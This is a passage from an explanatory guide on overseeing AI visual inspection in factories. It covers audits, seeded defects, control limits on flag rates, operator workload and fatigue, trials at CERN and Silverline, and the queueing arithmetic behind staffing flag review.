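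An audit is also slow to detect a decline. If the AI's detection rate fell from 95% to 85%, a week's sample would contain six missed defects on average instead of two. If the factory investigated whenever it found six or more in a week, it would notice the decline in a given week only 55% of the time, even with a perfect inspector. Each week of delay would let the AI pass another 40 defective units.

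The inspector is not perfect either, so the count needs a correction:

missed defects per hour = defects found / (hours × share sampled × inspector's detection rate)

If an inspector catches 70% of the defects that the AI misses and finds seven in 200 hours, the AI probably missed about ten, or 0.05 an hour. Without this correction for defects the inspector overlooks, a careless inspector makes the AI look better than it is.

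A factory can find more missed defects with the same number of inspections by sampling more heavily from units that only just passed. In the earlier table of score bands, the 99 units an hour just below the original threshold contained 0.4 of the 0.5 defects missed each hour. If the operator inspects 47 units an hour from this band and 47 from the 842 with lower scores, the sample contains a missed defect about every five hours instead of every 20. To estimate the total number of missed defects, engineers count each defect found in the upper band as about two and each one found in the lower band as about 18, because the operator inspects about one in two units from the upper band and one in 18 from the lower. The operator still needs to sample the lower band because the AI may give a very low score to a type of fault that was not in its training data.

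### Mixing passed images into the queue at CERN

If the audited units arrive in a separate pile, the inspector knows that nearly all of them are good. Mixing them with the flagged units prevents this. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, does something similar when it inspects silicon sensors for its CMS detector.

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a system in which a microscope takes an average of 335 photographs of each sensor. Software divides every photograph into 408 patches and flags the whole photograph if any patch seems to show a scratch, stain or speck of dust. An inspector then accepts or rejects each marked patch and can mark others. The inspector's queue also includes 10% of the unflagged photographs. Grönroos and colleagues explain that an inspector who saw only flagged photographs would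 tend to trust the software and approve every flag.

Grönroos and colleagues tested the software on 5,030 photographs taken after it went into use. It missed 12 of about 470 abnormal photographs, or 2.5%. Ten of the 12 showed light scratches or small specks of dust, and the other two showed kinds of fault new to the software. On a separate test set, it missed 5.2%. Some of the missed faults lay on the boundary between two patches of the grid, so the researchers propose checking unflagged photographs again with the grid shifted by half a patch.

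The added images are a poor way to count missed faults. The software passed about 4,300 of the photographs, and a random tenth of these would have contained, on average, just over one of the 12 faults. The researchers found all 12 because they labelled every photograph, which takes under three hours at their figure of two seconds per image. A factory that stores its images could label every image from a few hours' production before relying on a new AI.

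Grönroos and colleagues did not compare inspectors with and without the extra images, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. About 62% of the flags their inspectors saw at CERN were correct, which encourages people to approve them all, whereas the operator on the example line has reason to dismiss flags because only 16% are correct.

Mixing in the 94 audited units would make this worse for the flagged ones, because the operator would see 153 units an hour and only 6% would be defective, instead of 16%. It would help a lot with the audited units, because the operator would expect a defect in one unit out of 16 instead of one in 1,900. The screen would have to hide the AI's score and markings until the operator had given a first answer, since otherwise the operator could easily tell which units had passed.

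### Seeded defects

Adding about 18 images of known defects to the mixed queue each hour would bring its share of defective units back to 16%. Embrey traces this idea to Wilkinson, who in 1964 proposed adding artificial signals to make real ones seem less rare. Artificial signals increase false alarms as well as detections, so Embrey recommends them only where false alarms do little harm and the artificial defects are easy to separate from the real ones afterwards. An audit meets the first condition fairly well, because someone can recheck anything the operator rejects.

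Seeded images also measure the operator's detection rate, which is an input to the audit formula. Kunar cites clinical work by Evans and colleagues in which researchers put a mammogram with a known cancer into a normal reading session, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

The seeded defects should appear regularly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents that sometimes made errors with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such errors that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small and the work was not inspection, but the results suggest that the effect of a single reminder fades quickly.

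To test the AI itself, the factory has to send real defective units past the camera, because an image inserted after the camera cannot reveal a dirty lens or a failing lamp. Suppose engineers keep 100 defective units and run them through before each shift, which takes six minutes at line speed. An AI that detects 95% of defects would miss five on average, and one that had fallen to 85% would miss 15. If the 100 units were a fresh random selection each time, an alarm set at 11 misses would catch that decline in 90% of tests and would go off in about 1% of tests when the AI was still at 95%. The random audit would need weeks to detect the decline as reliably.

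In practice the factory would reuse the same units, and an AI that is working normally should miss nearly the same ones every day. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* points out that inspecting one item many times gives information about the inspection and not about other items. A fixed set is therefore a poor way to estimate how many defects the AI misses in production, but it can show that something has changed. Even two or three new misses would be worth investigating. Engineers can also plot the units' scores, which may drift towards the threshold well before the AI starts to miss more of them.

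A seeded set contains only the faults that the factory already knows about, so it would not have included the two new kinds of fault that the CERN software missed. Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board models missed many more real defects on later production than on the original test data, which suggests that a seeded set can also go out of date. Engineers should keep images of the seeded units out of the AI's training data, replace units that have become worn or dirty, and add examples of every new fault. They should also mark each unit permanently and count the units at the end of the test, because the factory may otherwise ship one by mistake.

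### Blind second inspection

In a blind second inspection, another person judges the unit without knowing the first verdict. This usually finds more defects, but fewer than people expect. Embrey cites an example from Belbin in which a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects and a second found a further 16%, which was only 43% of those left. Sylla warned of this "fault rate effect". The first inspection makes defects rarer, and it also removes the obvious ones, so those left are harder to find.

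Different people find different defects, so a second inspector is better than the same one looking twice. Embrey describes a study by Harris and Chaney in which ten people independently inspected an electronic module. The total number of critical defects found rose until the sixth inspector and then levelled off, while the number of minor ones was still rising at the tenth. Rechecking only the items that the first inspector doubted isn't enough, because an inspector who has not noticed a defect has no reason to feel unsure. In See's study of weapons inspectors, a phased inspection based on their confidence did not effectively improve accuracy.

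Two independent inspections can also give an estimate of what both missed. If one inspector finds *n*₁ defects, the other finds *n*₂ and *m* of these are the same, then

estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

In the security-screening data in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, people correctly rejected 7,787 images and the machine 8,288, including 7,448 that both rejected. The machine missed 339 that people caught, and people missed 840 that the machine caught. The published breakdown has no category for images that both wrongly cleared. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 8,665, which would mean that both missed about 38.

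This estimate is too low if the same defects are hard for both the AI and the operator to detect. Suppose their errors on the example line have the correlation of 0.3 considered earlier. The formula would then put the number of defective units that both miss at about 0.02 an hour, when the real figure is 0.25, and the AI's miss rate at 2.8% instead of 5%. A factory should treat such estimates as a minimum.

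### Returns from later tests and customers

Later tests and customers find some defects that every inspector missed. An electrical test, for example, may reveal a bad solder joint that the camera could not see. This evidence takes the inspection station no extra work to collect, and only this evidence shows which defects matter to users. Embrey, again drawing on Belbin's work, describes a firm whose customers complained about faults that nobody had told the inspectors to look for. The inspectors were also rejecting products for faults that the customers did not care about.

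Returns are a poor warning of a failing AI because they can take weeks or months to arrive. They are also incomplete, because many customers throw away a cheap product without complaining and an electrical test does not detect scratches. Returns may also fall only because sales have fallen.

A returned unit also does not show whether the AI or the operator made the mistake. On the example line, 1.45 defective units an hour escape, of which the AI passed 0.5 and the operator cleared 0.95 after the AI had correctly flagged them. If the factory has stored the image, the score and the operator's decision under the unit's serial number, it can tell which happened and give the operator feedback. Missed faults halved in Drury and Addison's study, which is a reason to give this feedback quickly, starting with the results of the next test on the line.

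Seeded units are the best daily check, and a random audit is the best protection against faults that nobody thought to seed. Second inspections and returns are more useful for correcting the results of those two checks, because they can reveal defects that the first inspector or the camera could not see.

### Control limits for the flag rate

The flag rate, the share of all units that the AI flags, costs nothing to monitor. On the example line it is normally 5.9%. It varies by chance from hour to hour, so engineers need to know how large a change is worth investigating. A common convention is to set control limits three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side of the normal rate:

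limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a normal flag rate *p* of 0.059 and *n* = 1,000 units an hour, the standard deviation is 0.75 percentage points and the limits are about 3.7% and 8.1%. Chance alone would take the rate outside these limits roughly once in 400 hours. On a real line, flags often cluster, for example when a batch of material is dusty. Engineers should therefore check the limits against several weeks of their own records to avoid too many false warnings.

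The next table shows how the flag rate would respond to different problems.

| Situation | Flags per hour | Flag rate | Missed defects per hour | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59 | 5.9% | 0.5 | No |
| False alarms rise from 5% to 8% of good units | 88.7 | 8.9% | 0.5 | Yes, above |
| Detection rate falls from 95% to 85% | 58 | 5.8% | 1.5 | No |
| Defective units rise from 1% to 2% | 68 | 6.8% | 1.0 | No |
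| All scores fall, so the AI catches 85% of defects and flags 1% of good units | 18.4 | 1.8% | 1.5 | Yes, below |

Operators can use the flag rate to spot extra false alarms, but they would soon notice those anyway. The flag rate is almost useless for spotting a fall in the detection rate alone. Missed defects triple, but the AI flags only one fewer unit each hour. Even averaged over 500 hours, that difference would barely reach three standard deviations.

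A sudden fall in flags may mean that a change in the lighting has lowered every score, including those of defective units. The lower limit on the number of flags is still likely to get too little attention, because a fall looks like an improvement in the product and gives the operator an easier shift.

Engineers can detect such a change sooner by plotting the hourly average score. This applies Drury's advice about watching for shifts in the production process to the AI's scores. With 1,000 units an hour, a shift of a tenth of the normal spread in scores between units exceeds three standard deviations of the hourly average. This works for changes that affect every image, but it would not reveal a new type of defect that the AI cannot recognise, so the factory still needs the audit.

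A rate outside the limits does not show whether the product or the inspection has changed. PharmTech (2010) describes a company whose inspectors normally rejected 2 to 5% of vials for spots on the stoppers. Within several weeks the figure rose above 20%, which the article attributes to the lack of a fixed standard for comparison, not to worse vials. On an AI line, the seeded defective units and a similar set of good ones can provide that standard. If these units score the same as before, the product has probably changed. If their scores have moved, the fault is in the camera, the lighting or the software.

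The worst response to a high flag rate is to raise the threshold until the rate looks normal, because this hides the problem and lets more defective units through.

### When to return to manual inspection

Manual inspection is not automatically safer or cheaper than a weakened AI. If people inspected all 1,000 units an hour on the example line, they would miss one defective unit and wrongly reject 49.5 good ones each hour. Inspection and scrap would cost about 1,490 euros an hour. Reviewing only the units that a healthy AI flags costs about 79 euros an hour, including scrap, and misses 1.45 defective units. Switching to full manual inspection would therefore save money only if each missed defect cost more than about 3,100 euros.

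If the AI's detection rate fell to 85%, flag review would let 2.35 defective units through, and manual inspection would be cheaper once each missed defect cost more than about 1,050 euros. On the example line, where a missed defect costs 200 euros, the factory should keep the AI running while engineers repair it, but a manufacturer of brake parts or injectable medicines should not. Manual inspection would cost less if a second person rechecked the rejected units, since most of its cost comes from scrapping good ones.

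These sums require a known detection rate, and in a real failure nobody knows it yet. A factory with costly escapes should therefore agree on its rules in advance. It could stop relying on the AI's passes whenever one of these things happens:

- The AI passes a seeded unit with a dangerous defect that it has always caught before, and passes it again on a repeat run.
- The number of seeded units missed exceeds the agreed limit.
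- The flag rate falls below its lower limit and nobody can explain it within the hour.
- The audit, a later test or a customer finds a dangerous defect of a kind that the AI was supposed to detect.

A flag rate above the upper limit is less urgent if the seeded units still get their normal scores. The AI is then stopping too many good units, which is expensive but lets no extra defects through as long as the operator can keep up.

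The factory also has to deal with the units that the AI has passed since the last successful seeded test, because any of them could be defective. With one test per eight-hour shift, this could be more than 7,500 units, about 12 of them defective if the detection rate had been 85% throughout. With a test every two hours, it would be fewer than 1,900. The right interval depends on how many units the factory can hold back and reinspect, so a line that ships its products within the hour needs more frequent tests than one that stores them in a warehouse.

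One operator who normally reviews a flag each minute cannot inspect a whole unit every 3.6 seconds, so the line has to slow down or more inspectors have to join. Supervisors should tell the inspectors that about one unit in 100 is now defective. Embrey's experiments suggest that people adjust better to a change in the defect rate when they are warned of it. Without a warning, operators used to seeing units the AI has passed may go on expecting almost no defects.

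When engineers think they have fixed the fault, they should rerun the seeded units and then have the AI judge live production while people still make the decisions. Each defect that the inspectors find and the AI passes is a reason to wait before letting the AI decide. At 10 defective units an hour, an eight-hour shift gives about 70 defects for comparison, which is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to distinguish a 95% detection rate from a 92% one.

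## The operator's mental workload and attention

Audits, seeded defects and a return to manual inspection all depend on operators who can still concentrate and find a defect without help. An AI that does most of the inspecting spares operators tiring work, but can leave them with long uneventful stretches and less practice at finding defects.

### Four kinds of effort

Inspectors already have to search for defects and judge them. An AI that marks suspicious places reduces the searching but adds the work of checking the AI. On the example line, the operator has to consider 59 times an hour whether the flag is false and whether it marks the right place. Time pressure adds a separate demand, because it depends on how quickly units arrive as well as on how hard each one is to judge.

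If the AI decides the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to the operator, the operator searches less but faces harder decisions. Time pressure can also vary, so an operator can be bored and rushed within the same hour. Flags on the example line arrive about once a minute on average, but if they arrive at random, about 22 minutes of each hour will have no flag and about five will have three or more.

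### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The most popular way to measure workload is to ask people about it, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland developed this questionnaire at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in after finishing a task (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026). They rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

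The temporal demand scale measures time pressure fairly directly. Searching, deciding and checking the AI all count as mental demand, so the questionnaire cannot measure them separately.

The original scoring method weights the six ratings before combining them, but some studies just average them. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm either by remote control or through a more automated interface. The automated interface reduced their average workload from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The paper suggests that most of the reduction may have been in mental demand and effort, because both versions had the same time limits. If a factory adds AI to a line but keeps the same pace, the work might likewise become easier but no less rushed. An average of the six ratings would not show this, so a factory should look at each rating separately.

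The questionnaire also cannot show whether people inspect well. *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* (2026) tested an augmented-reality system for inspecting the steel bars that reinforce concrete. The overall workload score fell from 60.8 to 33.1, while inspectors' ratings of their own performance hardly changed. The steady ratings are weak evidence that quality held up, because inspectors do not know when they have overlooked a defect.

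Researchers disagree about what the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their own experiment, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire measured the same thing or responded well to differences between computer tasks. A factory can still learn from a large change in the same operators' ratings of the same job, but it can't usefully compare its scores with another factory's.

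### Eye tracking, pupil size and heart rate

Eye-tracking glasses record where a person looks and for how long, which can separate some of the kinds of effort that the questionnaire combines. The time before the operator first looks at a defect is mostly search, and the time from then until the verdict is mostly decision. Time spent looking outside the AI's markings roughly indicates how thoroughly the operator checks the AI. *A Visual Attention Analysis Method for Industrial Patrol Inspection* describes work by Cho and colleagues that combined eye tracking with object recognition to determine which parts of a product workers had looked at.

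*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, which covers 35 studies in real workplaces, associates high workload with wider pupils, fewer blinks and longer fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one spot). But long fixations can also be a sign of fatigue, which makes it harder to infer how tired or busy someone is from their eyes.

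In *Monitoring Visual Fatigue with Eye Tracking in a Pharmaceutical Packing Area*, Albarrán Morillo, Suárez-Pérez and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 43 operators who checked and packed medicines, for 20 minutes early in a shift and 20 minutes near its end. Fixations became longer and steadier from Monday to Friday, which the researchers took as a sign that fatigue builds up over the week.

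That conclusion is shaky. Each operator took part in only two sessions, both in one shift, so the comparison between days compares different people. The work also varied, since Thursday's sessions mostly involved the least demanding packing job. And operators rated their visual fatigue lower on Friday (6.92 on a scale from 0 to 12) than on Monday (7.83). The evidence of fatigue within a shift is better, because the same operators reported more of it near the end. However, their eye movements did not change significantly over the shift, and the researchers did not measure inspection errors.

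Pupil size measures mental workload well in the laboratory. It distinguished the easiest sums from the hardest as well as NASA-TLX did in *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*. It worked less well in the realistic workplace of *Mobile pupillometry in manual assembly* (Van Acker, Bombeke and colleagues, 2020). The 21 participants rated a complex assembly job as significantly more demanding than a simple one, but their average pupil size did not differ significantly between the two. Pupils also shrink in bright light, and Albarrán Morillo and colleagues discarded their pupil measurements because these mainly followed the factory's lighting.

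Ma, Monfared and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Cognitive Workload Using Physiological Measurements*, recorded the pupils and heartbeats of 25 people as they assembled an engine. They could use the data from only 17, partly because participants with corrective lenses blinked too much. Their pupil index counts the seven-second periods in which the pupils are wider than at rest. It separated the hardest stage of assembly from the other two but was poor at telling those two apart. The index also rose with the time people took, partly because a longer stage contains more seven-second periods.

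Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls when mental work gets harder. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports that it distinguishes work from rest much better than it distinguishes levels of difficulty. One common type of analysis needs at least five minutes of clean recording. The operator on the example line would review about five units in that time, so the analysis could not show which unit was hard to judge.

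Breathing also affects heart-rate variability, as *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability* points out, and monotonous tasks can raise it. In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, a study of 72 US Air Force clinicians in simulated missions, only one heart-rate-variability measure followed the clinicians' own ratings of mental demand and time pressure. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* concludes that it is still unclear whether heart measurements alone can assess a person's workload. Heart measurements are therefore a poor basis for deciding when an individual inspector needs a rest.

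### The Silverline trial

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* reports a trial on a working assembly line at Silverline, a maker of kitchen appliances in Turkey. It was one of five industrial trials in AI-PRISM, an EU-funded project on collaboration between people and robots.

Software tracks each cooker hood along the conveyor. When a hood has been in front of the robot for more than three seconds, the robot moves a camera and lights over the hood's glass and metal surfaces. The AI marks suspected defects on the operator's screen about half a second after the camera takes each image, and the system sounds an alert. The operator checks every marked place and decides whether to accept the hood. A second robot helps with functional tests, including checks of the motor's speed.

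The detector's accuracy of about 85% was limited mainly by false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit icons on the control panel for defects. The engineers had already added lights, fitted a lens that reduces glare and retrained the AI on images taken under the new lighting. They considered the remaining errors acceptable for a trial because an operator checked every flag, but these checks don't catch defects that the AI fails to flag.

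| Measure | Manual inspection | With the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per hood | 82 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Operators at the station | 3 | 1 |
| Looks at the hood | – | 82% fewer |
| Mental demand | – | Lower (p = 0.005) |
| Temporal demand | – | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.077) |
| Confidence in own ability at work | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Technology readiness | 3.18 | 2.88 |

The fall in mental demand is unlikely to be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur only about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. The evidence that time pressure fell is weaker. The operators' performance scores also fell, though not significantly (p = 0.089). On the standard form, a lower score means people think they did better.

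In interviews, operators welcomed the reduction in noise and physical effort, but several felt less engaged when the robots took over part of the job. Technology readiness, a measure of willingness to adopt new technology, was lower with the robots. The paper does not report the number of operators or a significance test for either this difference or the small fall in confidence, so either could be due to chance.

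The paper also doesn't report how many defective hoods escaped detection before or during the trial, so the shorter checking time is good evidence that the station became faster, but not that it caught defects more reliably. The 21-second reduction can't all be attributed to the AI, because the new station also changed the functional tests.

The 82% figure is uncertain because the paper's results describe it as a fall in the number of times operators looked at the hood, while its abstract and conclusion describe a fall in viewing time. The two could differ a lot, since an operator might look less often but for longer.

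### When operators look less

The engineers at Silverline wanted to reduce eye fatigue by having the robot do the scanning. Operators can safely ignore the unmarked parts of the hood as long as the AI marks every defect. But any defects it misses may go undetected, because operators no longer check those parts themselves.

The eye tracker would record the same fall in either case. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two cases either, because people who have stopped searching would also report less mental demand. Some loss of vigilance is plausible, because people in the mammogram experiments described earlier missed the most cancers when the computer had not marked them.

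Where operators look is more informative than how often they look. An operator who used to look at a hood ten times would now look about twice. On a white hood with two false alarms, the operator might look both times at the lit icons and never at the rest of the surface.

A factory could test this with seeded defects, including some that the AI does not flag. If operators find as many of the unflagged defects as they did before the robot arrived, looking less has saved effort without hurting detection. If they find fewer, the factory has to decide whether the AI misses so few defects that the drop doesn't matter.

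### Repeated false alarms

People who hear many false alarms tend to trust the alarm less, react more slowly and respond less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf phenomenon" and attributes it to cautious thresholds.

In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 people cared for patients with the default alarm settings and 15 with settings adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and answered more of them. Across all 30, people who reported a higher workload tended to answer fewer alarms (a correlation of −0.54). A large number of alarms could have both raised their workload and reduced how many they answered, so the correlation does not show that feeling overloaded made them ignore alarms.

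Results from driving studies are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings. It also cites simulator experiments in which the false alarm rate had little effect on how often drivers obeyed warnings. In one study, false alarms helped, because people who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. An inspector who distrusts the AI may likewise search more carefully for defects it has missed.

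An operator at a review station must give a verdict on every flagged unit, so the closest they can come to ignoring a flag is to glance at the unit and press "good". On the example line, an eight-hour shift brings 396 false alarms and 76 genuine flags, and about one in six runs of ten consecutive flags contains no defect. It is reasonable to expect operators to check less carefully under these conditions, but none of these studies measured this on a production line.

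False alarms with a common cause carry an extra risk. Operators at Silverline could soon learn to treat a marking on a lit icon as a false alarm, and they would nearly always be right. But they might then dismiss a genuine scratch beside an icon just as quickly. Training the AI on more images of good white hoods would address the cause. Raising the threshold would leave the cause in place and make the AI miss more defects on hoods of every colour.

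### Monotony, time pressure and loss of skill

Inspection accuracy sometimes declines as people work. Rožanec and colleagues report that people in the EU's STAR project labelled product images less accurately as the work went on. The researchers attributed this to fatigue. The IBM chip inspectors described earlier showed no such decline over half a day, so session length alone cannot predict a decline.

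Boredom could also explain a decline of this kind, in which case operators would need more to do rather than the rest that helps with tiredness. If a review takes 30 seconds, the operator on the example line spends half of each hour waiting. A low score for mental demand could then be a warning sign. The Silverline interviews offer some support for this concern, since operators felt less engaged in a job they rated as less demanding, but they don't show whether operators found fewer defects.

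The effects of time pressure are also uncertain. In the study of pathologists described earlier, time pressure made errors of overreliance larger but not more frequent. At Silverline, the pace of work and the method of inspection changed together, so the trial cannot show their separate effects.

The evidence for skill loss is mainly expert opinion. For *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) spent two years holding workshops and interviews with technology suppliers and manufacturers, in a project that included the car, aerospace and coatings industries. They warn that workers may come to depend on automation and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems. They did not measure inspectors' skills, and the confidence scores at Silverline are not a substitute, because people can remain confident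 while their skills decline.

Flag review probably threatens operators' skill at finding defects more than their skill at judging them. The operator on the example line still sees 76 of the 80 defective units made in a shift, so he or she gets plenty of practice at judging. But the AI has already marked a suspicious place on each one, so the operator gets much less practice at finding a defect on an unmarked surface. The factory will need that skill if the AI fails and people have to inspect everything again.

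### Breaks, job rotation and unaided inspection

Albarrán Morillo and colleagues recommend that operators take a short break every 20 to 30 minutes to rest their eyes by looking at something distant. They did not test this, but cite evidence that such pauses reduce eye strain from screens. On the example line, a two-minute break would leave only about two flagged units waiting, so it is easy to try. Better lighting is also worth trying. Most of their light measurements were below 500 lux, the recommended minimum for inspection, and operators reported the most visual fatigue when handling large trays on the most dimly lit line. The trays were also physically demanding, so the lighting may not have been the only cause. On an AI line, any change to the lighting also has to work for the camera.

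Software could instead send fewer cases to people as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tests this idea with simulated people, whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as they handle more cases. In the simulation, only handling cases causes fatigue, so waiting never tires them. That assumption leaves out monotony, and sending fewer cases to a bored operator could make the boredom worse.

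Job rotation is a sensible response to monotony if the next job is different enough. Moving from one inspection screen to another gives the eyes no rest, and moving to heavy work in poor light may replace one kind of fatigue with another. Alternating between reviewing AI flags, repairing defects and inspecting without AI would vary the work more. Repair work would also show operators which faults matter. A factory that tries rotation should compare operators' detection rates on seeded defects before and after, because making the job more pleasant may not improve inspection.

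The most direct way for operators to maintain their ability to search for defects is to inspect units regularly without the AI's help. Oppermann and colleagues propose that people check individual results and stay engaged in judging the AI. The audit sample described earlier gives operators some unaided practice because its units are unmarked. But it contains only about one missed defect every 20 hours, so operators also need seeded defects and prompt feedback on the ones they overlook.

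The factory could also give each operator a short weekly test of 100 stored images without markings, 16 of them showing known defects. The test would take about eight minutes at five seconds per image, the time workers took per decision in the Siemens experiment. Over four weeks, an operator who finds 90% of defects would miss about six of the 64, and one whose detection rate had slipped to 80% would miss about 13. Part of that difference could be chance, so an operator who has a poor month should get more practice and another test before anyone concludes that they have lost skill. The images should change each week so that operators don't learn to recognise the defective ones.

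## Effects on line speed and staffing

Tests, breaks and audits all take operators away from flagged units, so a factory can fit them in only if reviewing leaves some spare time. The operator on the example line receives about one flag a minute, so whether a review takes 45 seconds or 60 greatly affects how many people the line needs and how fast it can run.

### Where the seconds go

Workers in the Siemens experiment needed about five seconds to judge a photograph, but they didn't have to fetch, retest or put back a product. The next table gives an invented but plausible time budget for a station where the operator handles the product.

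| Step | Seconds | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the unit and opening its image | 8 | Matching serial numbers by hand |
| Looking at the marked place and the rest of the surface | 12 | A marking in the wrong place |
| Deciding | 5 | No written limit for slight faults |
| Recording the verdict and the reason | 5 | A long list of reason codes |
| Re-testing, averaged over all flagged units | 8 | Unclear photographs |
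| Returning the unit to the line or sending it to rework | 7 | Waiting for a gap on the belt |
| Total | 45 | |

Looking and deciding take only 17 of the 45 seconds. Better markings could shorten those two steps, but they would not affect the other 28 seconds.

Handling a board can take longer than inspecting it. *DVQI* (2023) describes a machine that photographs and checks assembled circuit boards. A board takes about 50 seconds when someone has to load and unload it, while an eight-inch square board on a conveyor takes about 20. The boards in the two cases may differ in size, so handling may not explain the whole difference. Still, one re-test on such a machine could take longer than the rest of the review, so operators should re-test only when the photograph is unclear.

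Operators can avoid most of the handling if they judge units from stored photographs and fetch only those they are unsure about. But they can no longer tilt every unit under a lamp to find defects the camera missed.

### Stopping the line or reviewing beside it

At a GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia, cameras look for faults such as the wrong gasket on an oven. When one spots a fault, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to summon staff, according to NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026). Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, says halting one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute.

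The example line could not work this way because stopping for 45 seconds at every flag would add 44 minutes to each hour of running and reduce output from 1,000 units an hour to about 576. Five out of six stops would be for good units.

Stopping the line makes sense when the next units are likely to have the same fault. The example line makes 12 or 13 units in 45 seconds, and if someone has loaded the wrong gaskets, all of them will be defective. A random scratch affects only one unit, so the line can divert that unit and keep running. A sensible compromise is to divert each flagged unit and stop the line only after several flags in a row. If flags on the example line are independent, four in a row will occur by chance about once in 88 hours.

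An operator can review a flagged unit beside the line only if the unit can wait and rejoin later. That is difficult when products have to stay in a fixed order, or when the material spoils or sets within minutes. If the next step would cover the suspected defect, the factory must hold the unit until the operator decides. Without a side lane, everything behind it has to wait too.

### The break-even flag rate

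Reviewing flags takes less labour than inspecting every unit by hand when

flag rate × review time < manual inspection time per unit

Suppose an inspector can check a unit on the belt in 5 seconds. With 45-second reviews, the break-even flag rate is 5/45, or 11%. The AI on the example line flags 5.9% of units, so reviewing flags takes 44 minutes for each hour of production, compared with 83 minutes for inspecting all 1,000 units. At the lower threshold from earlier, the AI flags nearly 16% of units and reviewing them takes 119 minutes. If the operator also spends 5 seconds on each unit in a 10% audit sample, the break-even rate falls to about 10%.

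Saving inspection time does not always let a factory use fewer staff. One reviewer who takes 45 seconds per unit can handle at most 80 flagged units an hour, or 8% of the line's output. If the flag rate is between 8% and 11%, reviewing flagged units takes less total time than manual inspection, but both need two people.

The rule also assumes that both methods find defects equally well. The earlier cost comparisons assumed that a full inspection costs 0.50 euros and catches 90% of defects. A five-second look is much quicker and may well catch fewer.

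Defective units that escape inspection also take up labour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI output and include the time spent correcting errors that get through. On the example line, 0.45 more defective units an hour escape under flag review than under manual inspection. If tracing and repairing each one takes the same operators more than about 87 minutes, flag review no longer saves labour.

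Break-even rates vary widely between products. *DVQI* reports that inspecting a circuit board by hand takes from a few minutes to more than ten. If manual inspection takes three minutes, a 45-second review saves time even when the AI flags every board, provided that operators check only the marked places. At CERN, Grönroos and colleagues found that 85% of the sensor photographs needed no human inspection. If the inspector also checks a tenth of those, they see about 24% of the photographs. Inspectors don't have to fetch or return stored photographs, so a review may take little longer than an ordinary inspection, and nearly any flag rate would save work.

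AI inspection can create work where people previously checked only a sample. In Food Manufacture's *Is AI vision worth the hype?* (2026), Yuegang Zhao of the equipment maker KPM Analytics explains that food companies commonly take samples from the line for routine checks, while an AI can inspect every item. If the example factory used to check 2% of its units by hand, those checks took 100 seconds an hour, whereas reviewing the AI's flags takes 44 minutes an hour. The extra work may be worthwhile because a 2% sample misses nearly every defective unit.

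### Why flagged units wait

An operator with 44 minutes of work an hour still has a queue at times, because flags arrive in clusters and some reviews take longer than others. The standard simple model assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary at random around their average. If λ is the number of flags an hour and μ the number of reviews one operator can complete in an hour, then

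average time at the station = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

With 45-second reviews, μ is 80 and a flagged unit spends on average 1/21 of an hour, or about 3 minutes, at the station, including both the wait and the review. With 60-second reviews, μ is 60 and the average is an hour. The increase is so large because the extra 15 seconds per review leave the operator almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

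| Flags per hour | Seconds per review | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average time at the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 45 | 1 | 74% | 2.9 minutes |
| 59 | 60 | 1 | 98% | 60 minutes |
| 59 | 60 | 2 | 49% | 1.3 minutes |
| 89 | 45 | 1 | 100% | No limit: the backlog grows |
| 89 | 45 | 2 | 55% | 1.1 minutes |

In the last two rows, false alarms rise from 5% to 8% of good units. The AI then raises 89 flags an hour, more than the 80 that even the faster reviewer can handle. The backlog grows by about nine units an hour and reaches about 70 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Singh and colleagues' general condition for avoiding a backlog is that the number of items referred each hour must be lower than the number of reviewers multiplied by the number each can complete in an hour.

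Supervisors can estimate the average delay by dividing the number of units on the bench by the number that leave each hour. If 59 units are on the bench and 59 leave each hour, the average delay is one hour. This method follows from Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to queues for human review of AI output.

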